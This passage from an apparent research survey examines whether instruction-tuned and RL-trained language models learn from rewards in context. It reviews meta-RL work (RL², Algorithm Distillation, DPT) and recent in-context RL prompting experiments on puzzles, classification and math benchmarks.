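*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes how Lu's group tested this. The group gave 22 tasks to models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) and separated the effect of examples in the prompt from that of instruction tuning. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks, one of which relied on memory and the other on grammar. The group concluded that the models' apparent reasoning abilities depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves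 performance without creating real reasoning.

Berti and colleagues object that these models are out of date. OpenAI's later model o3, for example, scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. This is a good objection to the conclusion about reasoning, but a weaker one to the explanation of instruction-following, because a high score doesn't show what the instruction triggered.

Three members of the original group, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych, ran a larger follow-up experiment in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025). They instruction-tuned 90 models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families, then gave the tuned models only an instruction and the base models examples. The tuned models' performance across tasks correlated significantly with that of their base models. On tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned models could solve only what the base models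 could solve from examples.

The hypothesis predicts such a correlation, but one would expect it even if the hypothesis were false. Some tasks are harder than others, and each pair of models shares the same pretraining, so their scores could rise and fall together even if the models worked in different ways.

The group also trained a model, SampleGen, to write examples of a task before answering, and then gave those examples to the base model. This tested whether a tuned model can work out the task from an instruction, and the group reports that SampleGen generalised to new tasks. But SampleGen writes examples because it was trained to, and the group acknowledges that the model's final answer may not depend on them. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary tuned models do something similar internally.

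In *Exploring the Relationship between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023) found that examples in the prompt change Llama-2's hidden states (the numbers it computes between input and output) as if the model had been tuned on those examples. To support the hypothesis directly, an instruction without examples would have to produce the same kind of change.

Hewitt's ranking experiment suggests a simpler explanation, that the base model has learned what responses to instructions look like and needs no implicit examples. If in-context learning includes every use of information in the context, as Lampinen and colleagues propose, Lu's hypothesis is true almost by definition, but it remains unproven if the term covers only learning from examples. Neither version of the hypothesis involves RL, and Bigoulaeva's group used only supervised training for its 90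 models.

### RL on constraints that a program can check

Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of thousands of models from a public leaderboard. It found a significant difference between pretrained models and those with further training, but none between instruction-tuned and RL-tuned models. These models differ in so many other ways that averaging across them could easily hide a real effect of RL, so the clearest way to measure what RL adds is to test the same model before and after it.

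Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on requests with constraints that a short program can check, such as a maximum number of sentences. The reward depended on whether the output met the constraints. They started from a version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already gone through supervised training and DPO:

| Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
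|---|---|---|
| IFEval: 25 types of constraint, also used in training | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench: 58 types of constraint not used in training | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2: general quality of responses | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K: school math | 84.3 | 83.2 |

The gain on IFBench is more impressive because those constraints were new to the model. The model had learned something general about meeting constraints from RL.

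The fall on AlpacaEval shows the drawback of this training. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, a rule that makes a good recipe nearly impossible to write. Many models prioritize the quality of the recipe, while the RL-trained ones tend to prioritize the rule, as their reward encouraged. The researchers suggest adding a second reward for overall quality.

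They also applied RL directly to Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning. It scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, where it followed unfamiliar constraints better than the trained Tülu model. But it scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on GSM8K. RL can therefore teach a base model to follow constraints of this kind without a supervised stage, though the resulting model is a poor assistant.

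It is less clear how much of this was new to the models. *VerIF* (2025) reports how often two models met the constraints in IFEval before this kind of RL. The rate was over 20% higher when they had 64 attempts and only one had to succeed than when they had a single attempt. The models could therefore already produce many compliant answers, and RL could improve their scores just by making those answers more likely. The figure probably overstates their ability, since 64 attempts also give a model many chances to meet a constraint by luck. There is a similar dispute about whether RL training adds reasoning ability.

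### When the reward ignores the instruction

RL for reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) trained Qwen-2.5 models on about 40,000 math problems, using either supervised training or RL with a reward for the outcome. Both methods improved the models' reasoning but not their instruction-following, which the paper describes as dulled by the training. Supervised training had this effect too, so RL itself is probably not the cause. A model that solves a math problem correctly gets the same reward whether or not it obeyed a request to answer in French, so nothing in the training preserves the habit of following such requests.

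Some of the trouble may come from reasoning at length before answering, however the model was trained. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning sometimes made them less likely to follow instructions. Models are also bad at following instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to use or how long it should be. In *ReasonIF* (2025), fewer than 25% of the chains of thought from each open model tested, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, followed such instructions, and the models did worse on harder problems. Neither set of tests compared a model before and after RL, so they can't show that RL caused the failures.

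More RL can restore some of the lost ability to follow instructions. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used signals from the reasoning models themselves as the reward, and reported much better instruction-following with no loss of reasoning performance. RL improves instruction-following when the reward depends on it, and may well weaken it otherwise.

### Having been trained by RL and doing RL now

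InstructGPT was trained partly with rewards, but a user who asks it for a summary doesn't give it a reward. The model writes the summary using a policy that RL produced earlier, and its weights stay the same. In the same way, a chess program trained by RL can play a game with its weights fixed and learn nothing from the result.

InstructGPT's training didn't give it practice at learning from rewards in its context. Each episode ended when the reward arrived, and the training algorithm used the reward to change the weights. The reward never appeared in the model's context, so the model couldn't respond to a low score by trying a different answer. Meta-RL, unlike ordinary RL on single responses, does train models to adapt in this way.

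When a model obeys "be brief" on its first attempt, it has not yet received any reward in that conversation. This is true of both InstructGPT and Hewitt's response-tuned Llama-2, which was tuned without instructions or rewards.

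## Can training produce a learner that does reinforcement learning inside the prompt?

Training can produce a network that does reinforcement learning while its weights stay fixed. Two research groups showed this in 2016 with small networks that played simple games of chance. The groups trained each network on thousands of tasks in which it could do well only by learning from its rewards. Most language models get little training of this kind, though some recent projects provide it.

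### Training a network to adapt

The method, meta-RL, has two levels of learning, which Duan, Schulman and colleagues call "slow" and "fast" in *RL²* (2016). At the slow level, an ordinary RL algorithm changes the weights over many tasks. Fast learning happens within a single task, without changing the weights.

The networks in these experiments are recurrent, meaning they read their input one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. The input includes the network's last action and the reward that followed, so the internal state can record what has worked so far, much as a language model's context can.

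In RL², a trial consists of $n$ episodes in the same randomly chosen task $M$. The internal state carries over from one episode to the next and resets when a new trial begins. Leaving aside the discount on later rewards, the slow level looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_n\right]$$

where $R_e$ is the total reward in episode $e$. A network trained on $R_1$ alone would have no reason to find out anything that helps only later. With the whole sum as the objective, exploring early can pay off, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is why the method needs no explicit instruction to explore. In a maze with a hidden target, for example, the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go straight to the target in the second.

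### A two-armed bandit

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, began with a two-armed bandit, which is like a slot machine with two levers. Each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and otherwise nothing. The player doesn't know the probabilities and has 100 pulls.

Suppose the left arm pays 30% of the time and the right arm 80%. The network pulls left and gets 0, then pulls right and gets 1. If every payoff probability was equally likely at the start, the best estimates are now 1/3 for the left arm and 2/3 for the right. Pulling only the right arm from now on would work here, but it would be a mistake on a machine where the worse arm happened to win first.

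Thompson sampling, a standard method for this problem, draws one plausible payoff probability for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the higher draw. After these two pulls, it would choose the right arm with probability 5/6. It still tries the left arm sometimes, but less and less often if that arm keeps losing.

Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 such bandits with new payoff probabilities each time, then froze the weights and tested it on 300 more. They measured regret, which is the expected reward lost by not pulling the better arm. The network had lower regret than Thompson sampling and than UCB (upper confidence bound), a method that favours arms it has tried less often. The network did worse than the Gittins index, a method designed to be optimal. These results come from the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical configuration would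 have done worse.

When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. In a bandit task, unlike a programming task, the rewards are the only sign of which choices were good, so this result is clear evidence that the network was learning from them.

The network also learned a different algorithm from the one that trained it. In a version with eleven arms and five pulls, one arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid at most 1, but its exact payoff showed which arm paid 5. The network learned to pull the informative arm first and the best arm after that. When payoffs changed during an episode, it adjusted its effective learning rate to how quickly they changed.

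The networks learned a method suited to the tasks they were trained on. Networks trained on bandits with linked payoffs, where one arm's payoff probability was always 1 minus the other's, did worse on bandits with independent arms.

Duan's group tested larger bandits. The table gives the average total reward:

| Arms | Pulls | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
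| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² fell behind on the largest problem. To find out why, the researchers trained the same type of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it performed as well as that method. The network trained by imitation therefore learned from rewards better than the one trained by RL, because the slow RL algorithm had not found a strategy that the network was capable of.

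### Imitating a learner

Algorithm Distillation uses imitation from the start. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary RL algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks. They recorded every observation, action and reward, from the first aimless attempts to the final skilled ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the algorithm's next action from the preceding part of the record. The loss is

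$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_n \sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action at step $t$ of the $n$-th record, $o_t^{(n)}$ is the observation, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is everything before it. This is the same kind of objective as next-token prediction. Nothing in it tells the transformer to maximise reward. But the recorded behaviour gets better over time, so an accurate prediction has to be slightly better than the behaviour in the context.

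In the tests, the transformer started each new task with an empty context, which it filled with its own actions and their rewards. One task, Dark Room, is a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The player knows only its position and whether it has just received a reward. In a harder version, the player must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, whose possible positions make 6,561 different tasks. The training records covered fewer than 2,000 of these, and the transformer reached near-optimal performance on tasks that were mostly new to it.

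Laskin and colleagues also trained a transformer on expert play alone. It mostly failed to learn from trial and error, since its training data showed no learning. When the researchers filled both models' contexts with records of mediocre play, the expert-trained model roughly kept to that level, while the model trained on learning records improved until it was nearly optimal. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes.

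A test with ten-armed bandits makes it less likely that Algorithm Distillation had only memorised which actions tend to win. The reward was usually on the odd-numbered arms in training and on the even-numbered arms in the test. Algorithm Distillation still did almost as well as UCB, the algorithm it had learned from, whereas RL² and the expert-trained model did not adapt.

These results make the contrast between imitation and RL less sharp, because a model trained only by imitation can improve from rewards in its context if it imitates a learner. Pretraining on text could in principle have the same effect, but the text would need to include records of repeated attempts that get better. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* that most naturally occurring data lacks the structure needed to model interactions.

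### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, left out the learning records. Each training example for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) contains a log of interactions with some task, a state in that task, and the best action in that state. The log can come from random play. Training makes the best action more probable given the log and the state:

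$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the log, $s$ is the state and $a^*$ is the best action, which the researchers can work out because they created the task. This training is instructive in Sutton and Barto's sense, since every example includes the correct answer. In a new task, the trained model gets only actions and rewards, so its feedback is evaluative.

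On five-armed bandits, DPT explored about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, although nobody had trained it to explore. To minimise its training loss, the model must give each action the probability that it is the best one, given the log. A model that samples its actions from these probabilities is doing Thompson sampling. When the log is short, the probabilities are spread over several arms, so the model tries all of those arms.

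Lee and colleagues proved that DPT, with slightly modified training, is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which a learner draws one possible task from its posterior (its updated beliefs about which task it faces) and acts optimally for that task. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) puts DPT and other supervised methods into one theoretical framework, where a transformer sees the interactions that one algorithm collected and learns to predict an expert algorithm's actions.

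DPT also worked on 20 Dark Room goals that were not in its training data. Given logs of random play with an average total reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5 on average. If the log included a visit to the goal, the model went straight there. Algorithm Distillation did less well with random logs because it had learned to improve on the behaviour in its context rather than jump to the best action.

DPT needs correct answers to train on, which limits where it can be used. However, training it on the actions of agents that had learned by RL worked almost as well.

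### Testing the Bayesian explanation

The proof about DPT describes precisely what a transformer might be doing with the rewards in its context. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this description fits transformers trained in practice. They derived two conditions that a posterior sampler must meet and checked both on bandits.

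The first is that only the totals for each arm should matter. If an arm's payoff probability never changes, a learner needs only the number of pulls and the total reward for that arm, not the order of the rewards. Losing once and then winning twice on an arm should therefore have the same effect as winning twice and then losing. Chen and colleagues sorted the entries in each context from lowest to highest reward and compared the model's action probabilities before and after sorting. For bandits with continuous payoffs, they also replaced the individual rewards with others that had the same total.

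The second condition is the martingale property. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Let the model continue its own context by generating $m$ further actions and rewards. Its probability of choosing action $a$ may go up or down, but on average it should stay the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n\big] = \pi(a \mid D_n)$$

The two-armed bandit above shows why. After one loss on the left and one win on the right, Thompson sampling chooses the right arm with a probability of 83%. Another win there would raise this to 90%, and a loss would lower it to 70%. The learner estimates a 2/3 chance of winning on the right arm, so the average is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 70\%$, which is 83% again. If the average were higher, the learner would expect to favour the right arm more after the next pull, so its current probability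 of choosing that arm should already be higher.

DPT predicts actions but not rewards, so it can't generate a sequence of future actions and rewards. DPT′ and GDPT are variants built to do this. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling.

All three models failed every test of the first condition. DPT′ also failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two. In one type of bandit, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling, but it violated both conditions there too. A model can evidently make decisions as good as Thompson sampling's without processing the evidence in the same way.

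Sensitivity to order was not the main cause of these failures. The researchers built versions of DPT and DPT′ that ignore the order of their context by design. These passed the sorting test automatically but still failed when the individual rewards changed, and the new DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

These failures are easy to overstate because, with 5,000 samples per test, even a small systematic difference is statistically significant. A context sorted from lowest reward to highest is also very unlike anything in the training data, so a model might fail on it and still be close to Bayesian in normal use. The martingale tests avoid this second problem by starting from ordinary contexts.

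DPT′ is a questionable subject for the martingale test, however, because it is trained to predict the reward of the best arm rather than the arm it pulls. Suppose one arm is known to win half the time and nothing is known about the other. A perfectly trained DPT′ would generate wins on the unknown arm 75% of the time instead of 50%. Its probability of choosing that arm would then drift, on average, from 50% to about 56% after a single simulated pull. GDPT doesn't have this mismatch, so its failures are better evidence.

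The models were also tiny, with four layers each, and the tasks were all bandits. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied a similar martingale test to ordinary in-context learning in full-sized language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. According to Chen and colleagues, the study found systematic violations of the martingale property on synthetic tasks.

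These tests count against the explanation that models learn from rewards in context by sampling from a posterior. The models may still be doing RL, since some good reward learners, such as UCB, don't sample from a posterior. The tests leave open what the models do instead.

### What most language-model training leaves out

In the successful experiments, the model's training contexts contained earlier actions with their rewards, and the model needed that information because the task couldn't be identified from the start. To ensure this, Laskin's group excluded any environment where the first observation would reveal the task.

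Ordinary RL training for language models usually has neither feature. In InstructGPT's training, for example, the rewards don't enter the model's context. Even GRPO samples its several replies to each prompt independently. The prompt also normally states the task. A model told to "answer in French" can earn the reward by following the instruction, without learning anything from rewards in its context. Training a model to follow clear instructions therefore creates little pressure for it to develop RL of its own.

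Training can teach a model to use feedback from earlier in the same episode, so the context doesn't need to span several episodes. In Wang's bandit, all 100 pulls belonged to one episode. Similarly, a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the bug within one long attempt has feedback in its context. Even single-attempt RL can train it to use that feedback, because doing so improves the final result.

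Tajwar and colleagues trained language models in this way with a method called PAPRIKA. They built ten groups of text-based tasks in which the model has to gather information over several turns, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship and a murder mystery. The model attempted each task many times. The researchers then paired its best attempt at each task with a randomly chosen worse one, and used a version of DPO for multi-turn conversations to make the better attempt more likely. They report that training on some groups of tasks improved performance on groups left out of training.

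The PAPRIKA paper describes this as teaching in-context RL, but under the narrow definition the label fits only part of the training. In twenty questions, the model gets answers such as "No", which tell it about the hidden word but don't score its questions. The score for the whole game comes at the end and goes only to the training algorithm. The bandit tasks are closer to RL, since the model sees the reward of each arm it tries. PAPRIKA's results show that language models can learn general habits of gathering information, which RL needs but which are also useful without rewards.

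### Training over repeated attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues apply the RL² idea to language models more directly in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025). In their method, LaMer, the model makes up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. The earlier attempts and reflections stay in its context for the next attempt.

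Training then gives credit across attempts. If $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward that follows step $t$ within attempt $n$, the action at that step gets the total credit

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, counted from zero, and $\gamma$ sets how much later attempts matter. The default is 0.6. Suppose a success is worth 1, with no discount within an attempt, and the model succeeds on its third try. The actions in the second attempt then get a credit of 0.6, and those in the first get 0.36. Single-attempt RL would give both failed attempts nothing. Training also rewards each reflection according to how well the next attempt goes.

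The researchers tested LaMer with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They gave LaMer and ordinary RL the same number of attempts per training step, with eight sequences of three for LaMer and 24 independent attempts for RL. LaMer's success rate was 11 percentage points higher than RL's on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 points higher on Minesweeper, and 19 points higher on a simulated shopping site. The researchers also report that LaMer did better than RL on harder and previously unseen tasks.

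A model trained with one of the ordinary RL algorithms solved 48.8% of Minesweeper boards on a single attempt and only 51.6% when allowed three. It had settled on a fixed way of playing and mostly repeated it. LaMer's model kept more variety in its moves, which helps explain the gains.

Reflection without the training didn't help much either. On Sokoban, the untrained Qwen3-4B solved 12.1% of puzzles within three attempts when it wrote reflections and 12.9% with a plain prompt. This small model evidently had to be trained to use its earlier failures, though other models may be able to learn from scored attempts without such training.

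LaMer trains the model's weights with meta-RL, but its results don't establish how the trained model uses rewards. A sequence of attempts ends as soon as one succeeds, so every earlier attempt in the context is a failure. The model therefore practices avoiding what failed, with the help of advice it writes in its reflections, but gets little practice at repeating a whole successful attempt. It could also be following its reflections as instructions, which it could already do before this training.

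A protocol that continues after a success would give a more direct test. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) evaluates models over a set number of episodes in one fixed task and keeps the whole transcript in the context, which can therefore include successes as well as failures. The paper treats any rule that turns such a history into action probabilities as an online RL algorithm. That definition includes a model that ignores rewards completely, so a model could meet it and still fail the check that Wang's group ran in 2016, when they removed the reward.

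## Do language models improve when shown scores for their own attempts?

Language models often do better after seeing their own attempts with a verdict or score on each, even without special training for it, but they learn much more from their successes than from their failures. They are also poor at deciding what to try next, so most of the successful experiments either prompted them to vary their answers or used code to make them.

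### A stream of questions marked right or wrong

Monea and colleagues tested models on five classification tasks. In one of them, Banking77, the model must assign one of 77 labels to a customer's message to a bank, such as a question about changing a PIN. The prompt doesn't list the labels. After each answer, the model receives a sentence that calls the answer correct or wrong but doesn't give the right label. The attempts and feedback build up in the context over as many as 10,000 messages. Every 500 messages, the researchers measured accuracy on 500 separate test questions.

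The simplest method, putting every past attempt in the prompt, mostly failed. Keeping only the correct attempts worked much better, especially at a high temperature, which makes the model's choices more random and so leads it to try more labels. But accuracy could still drop suddenly before recovering.

This instability is hard to avoid when a model's own answers become its later examples. In a related experiment, the researchers kept eight separate contexts for Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model. One context became so biased towards a single label that the model gave no other answer, and the bias then spread to the other contexts.

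The method that reduced the instability, Stochastic ICRL, also keeps only correct attempts, but includes each one in the prompt with a probability of 10%. It makes a new selection for every question, so the model keeps seeing different examples. This varies its answers without a high temperature. The table compares the methods by their final accuracy:

| Model and task | No examples | All attempts | Correct attempts only | Random tenth of correct attempts | Examples with true labels |
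|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Banking77 | 17.2% | 10.4% | 64.8% | 66.0% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CLINC150 (150 labels) | 24.6% | 29.2% | 83.6% | 81.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Banking77 | 6.2% | 17.4% | 57.2% | 72.2% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CLINC150 | 15.4% | 10.8% | 80.2% | 83.8% | 96.0% |

Random selection made learning steadier even where it didn't raise the final score. The researchers measured steadiness by the rank correlation between accuracy and time, which is 1 if accuracy never falls. For Qwen2.5-7B on Banking77, the correlation was 0.69 with all the correct attempts and 0.99 with a random tenth of them.

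Larger models benefited more. With Stochastic ICRL on Banking77, the 500-million-parameter Qwen2.5 rose from 14.6% to 36.4%, while the 72-billion-parameter version rose from 21.2% to 79.4%.

A label such as "declined transfer" already suggests which messages it fits. To remove this help, the researchers replaced each label with the word "label" and a number. Llama still rose from 2.0% to 45.4% on Banking77 and from 0.8% to 27.6% on CLINC150 with only its correct attempts in the prompt. It could not have learned these pairings in pretraining, so it must have learned them from the context. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B reached only 17.4% on Banking77 under the same conditions, although it did well when given one true example of each label at the start.

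A guess that happens to be correct enters the prompt as an example for similar messages. Monea's group attributes the strong results to this exploration and filtering, combined with the model's ordinary ability to learn from demonstrations.

### Learning from failures

Adding the wrong answers back into Stochastic ICRL lowered Llama's final accuracy from 66.0% to 45.8% on Banking77 and from 81.4% to 58.2% on CLINC150. With only wrong answers in the prompt, Llama's accuracy rose slightly on Banking77, from 17.2% to 21.4%, and fell on CLINC150, from 24.6% to 20.8%.

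Successes should help more than failures, because on Banking77 a verdict of "correct" identifies the label, while "wrong" rules out only one of 77. But that doesn't explain why adding failures made the model worse, since a good learner could at least ignore them. The failures didn't crowd successes out of the prompt either, because each attempt was included independently with a 10% chance. One plausible explanation is that the model treats a message followed by a wrong label as an example to copy, despite the verdict. The models also had to give a label directly, and Monea and colleagues suggest that they might learn from mistakes if they could reason about them first.

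In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in a much simpler task. Their main model, an early Anthropic model called Claude 1.2, made 96 visits to four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. The prompt listed the results so far, and the model chose which machine to play next.

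The researchers then fitted a standard psychological model of learning to Claude's choices. It assumes that the player keeps an estimate $V$ of what each machine pays and updates it after each reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The team's best fit used a rate of 0.86 for results better than expected and a separate rate of 0.08 for results worse than expected. If the estimate is 25 cents, a win raises it to 46.5 cents, but a loss lowers it only to 23 cents.

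The imbalance depended on how the prompt described the choice. When Claude also learned what the other machine would have paid, the imbalance reversed for that machine, and bad results counted for more than good ones. When the prompt attributed a play to someone else, good and bad results counted equally. Earlier experiments had found the same patterns in people.

Learning more from good results can be a sensible strategy. Schubert's group used meta-RL to train a small transformer on tasks like these. The transformer developed the same three patterns and earned more than either Claude or the human players. The main imbalance also appeared in seven other language models, including versions of Llama-2 without chat tuning, so it doesn't depend on RL from human feedback.

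The researchers acknowledge that the learning rates describe the choices, not the computation behind them. A player that tends to repeat its last choice for no particular reason would also seem to ignore its losses.

### An algorithm made of prompts

Monea's models faced a new question each time. Song and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, had models attempt the same task again and again. Their method, ICRL prompting, needs a model with fixed weights $\theta$, a reward function, a description of the task, an instruction about how to use past attempts, and an empty store of attempts called the buffer. Each round goes as follows:

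1. Build a prompt from everything in the buffer, the task description and the instruction.
2. Let the model write its response one token at a time, adding each token to the text.
3. Calculate the reward for the text after each token. It is zero for most tokens, and it may be zero until the response is complete.
4. When the response ends, save it in the buffer with its rewards.
5. Start the next round.

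This method doesn't change $\theta$ and, unlike Monea's best methods, it keeps the failed attempts, so any improvement must come from how the model uses a longer record.

The instruction comes in two versions. In the "preset" version, the instruction in even-numbered rounds is to write a response completely different from all earlier ones, and in odd-numbered rounds it is to write one that can earn higher rewards. In the "autonomous" version, the prompt describes both options in every round and lets the model choose.

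Song and colleagues count the trade-off between exploring and exploiting as part of their evidence for RL. In the preset version, however, the experimenters' code determines when the model is prompted to explore. The rise and fall in the success rate on the Game of 24 from round to round therefore mostly shows that the model is following instructions. The autonomous version is better evidence, though even there the prompt includes an explanation of exploring and exploiting.

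Asking for higher rewards in every round, with no exploration rounds, worked about as well as the two main versions. The gains therefore don't depend on instructions to explore. But the prompt still asked for higher rewards, so a model could improve in the same way by following instructions.

### Puzzles, stories and a science game

In the Game of 24, GPT-4.1 combined two of the remaining numbers at each step. The same model, given a different prompt, then scored each step 3 if the remaining numbers could surely make 24, 1 if they probably could, and 0 if they could not.

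One example in the paper uses the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The model, GPT-4.1, added 9 and 10 to get 19, subtracted 13 to get 6, and then added 4 to get 10. It gave its first two steps a score of 3 each and the last a 0. These scores show where the attempt went wrong, so they are more informative than a single score for the whole attempt. Keeping the first two steps leaves only the multiplication 6 × 4.

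Song and colleagues compared their method with three others. Best-of-N draws independent answers and keeps the best. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer in words and revises it. In Reflexion, the model uses the reward to write a reflection on its attempt, then reads the reflection before trying again. In the Game of 24 results, a puzzle counts as solved if any of 50 attempts was right. GPT-4.1 mini played the text-based game ScienceWorld, and the results are the best score so far out of 100, averaged over 30 tasks.

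| Method | Game of 24 | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL prompting, preset | 90% | 88 |
| ICRL prompting, autonomous | 84% | 87 |
| Best-of-N | 49% | 75 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |

ICRL prompting has a very large lead in the Game of 24, but counting the best of 50 attempts favours any method that produces varied answers. Independent samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, while ICRL prompting shows the model its earlier attempts and asks for something new. Variety doesn't explain the whole lead, because performance was clearly worse when the model was asked for different answers without seeing any scores.

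The rules also allowed only one short solution per attempt. Under these rules, GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the puzzles on a single attempt. It solved 47% when the prompt let it reason at length and correct itself within one response. A single long response therefore did about as well as 50 rounds of Self-Refine without any scores.

In ScienceWorld, the rewards come from the game. Preset ICRL prompting beat Self-Refine by five points, a much smaller lead than in the Game of 24. The record in the prompt also contains the game's replies. In one attempt, the command "use cup on substance in toilet" got the reply "I'm not sure how to do that". Even without a score of 0, that reply shows that the command doesn't work.

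The writing task was to produce four short paragraphs, each ending with one of four unrelated sentences chosen in advance. GPT-4.1 wrote the passages and scored their coherence from 1 to 10. In a separate automatic evaluation that compared pairs of passages and adjusted for length, ICRL prompting beat Reflexion 59% of the time, Self-Refine 86%, and Best-of-N 94%. Over another 50 rounds, ICRL prompting kept improving, while Self-Refine levelled off and then declined. But those later gains are in the coherence score, which the model was trying to raise.

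### Competition mathematics

The team also tested four open models, or versions of them, on two American school competitions, AIME and HMMT. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Competition | Single attempt | Self-Refine | Reflexion | ICRL prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
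| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning mode | HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Phi-4 | AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Phi-4 | HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

Song and colleagues write that ICRL prompting consistently beats the other methods "in all settings", but in their own figures it leads in only four of these eight comparisons, ties in three and loses one to Self-Refine. Phi-4 also did slightly better with Self-Refine in the writing task. Most of the scores are multiples of 3.3, which suggests sets of 30 problems. If so, several of the differences amount to only one or two problems.

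The source of the reward also matters, because a model assigned it by comparing each answer with the official one. The record therefore contained some information about which answers were wrong. A student who could submit 30 answers and get a mark for each would also do better than one who had to submit their first answer.

### When the score is the only source of new information

GPT-4.1 can judge a Game of 24 step or a story from what it already knows, so those experiments don't show whether the model learned anything from the scores that it couldn't have worked out itself. Song and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 scientific papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the generated one.

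A model can learn the topic from the title, but it has to infer most of the other details from the scores. If a new draft mentions a different dataset and the score goes up, that suggests the real abstract mentions that dataset too, so the model can keep it in the next draft.

ICRL prompting, which shows the model its earlier attempts and their scores, reached 0.59 after 200 rounds and was still improving. Reflexion levelled off at 0.46, and Self-Refine, which gives the model no scores, levelled off at 0.45. Best-of-N, which samples each attempt independently, reached 0.44 with 1,024 attempts, about five times as many as ICRL prompting used.

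This is the strongest behavioural evidence in the paper that models use the scores, though it doesn't show how much they learned about each abstract. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so a model could raise it by writing longer abstracts with more of the usual vocabulary. Discovering that longer drafts score better would still be learning from reward, but it would be much simpler than discovering what a paper says. Measuring precision as well, or fixing the length, would distinguish between these two kinds of learning.

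### Rewards from a majority vote

Outside a benchmark, there is often no official answer from which to calculate a reward. *TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a vote instead. Given a question, the method finds similar questions in the unlabelled test set. The model answers each of these eight times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Answers that match it get a message of praise, and the others get a message saying they are wrong and asking the model to find the mistake. The model then comments on its own answer, and all of this goes into the context. Finally, the model answers the original question eight times, and another vote decides the result.

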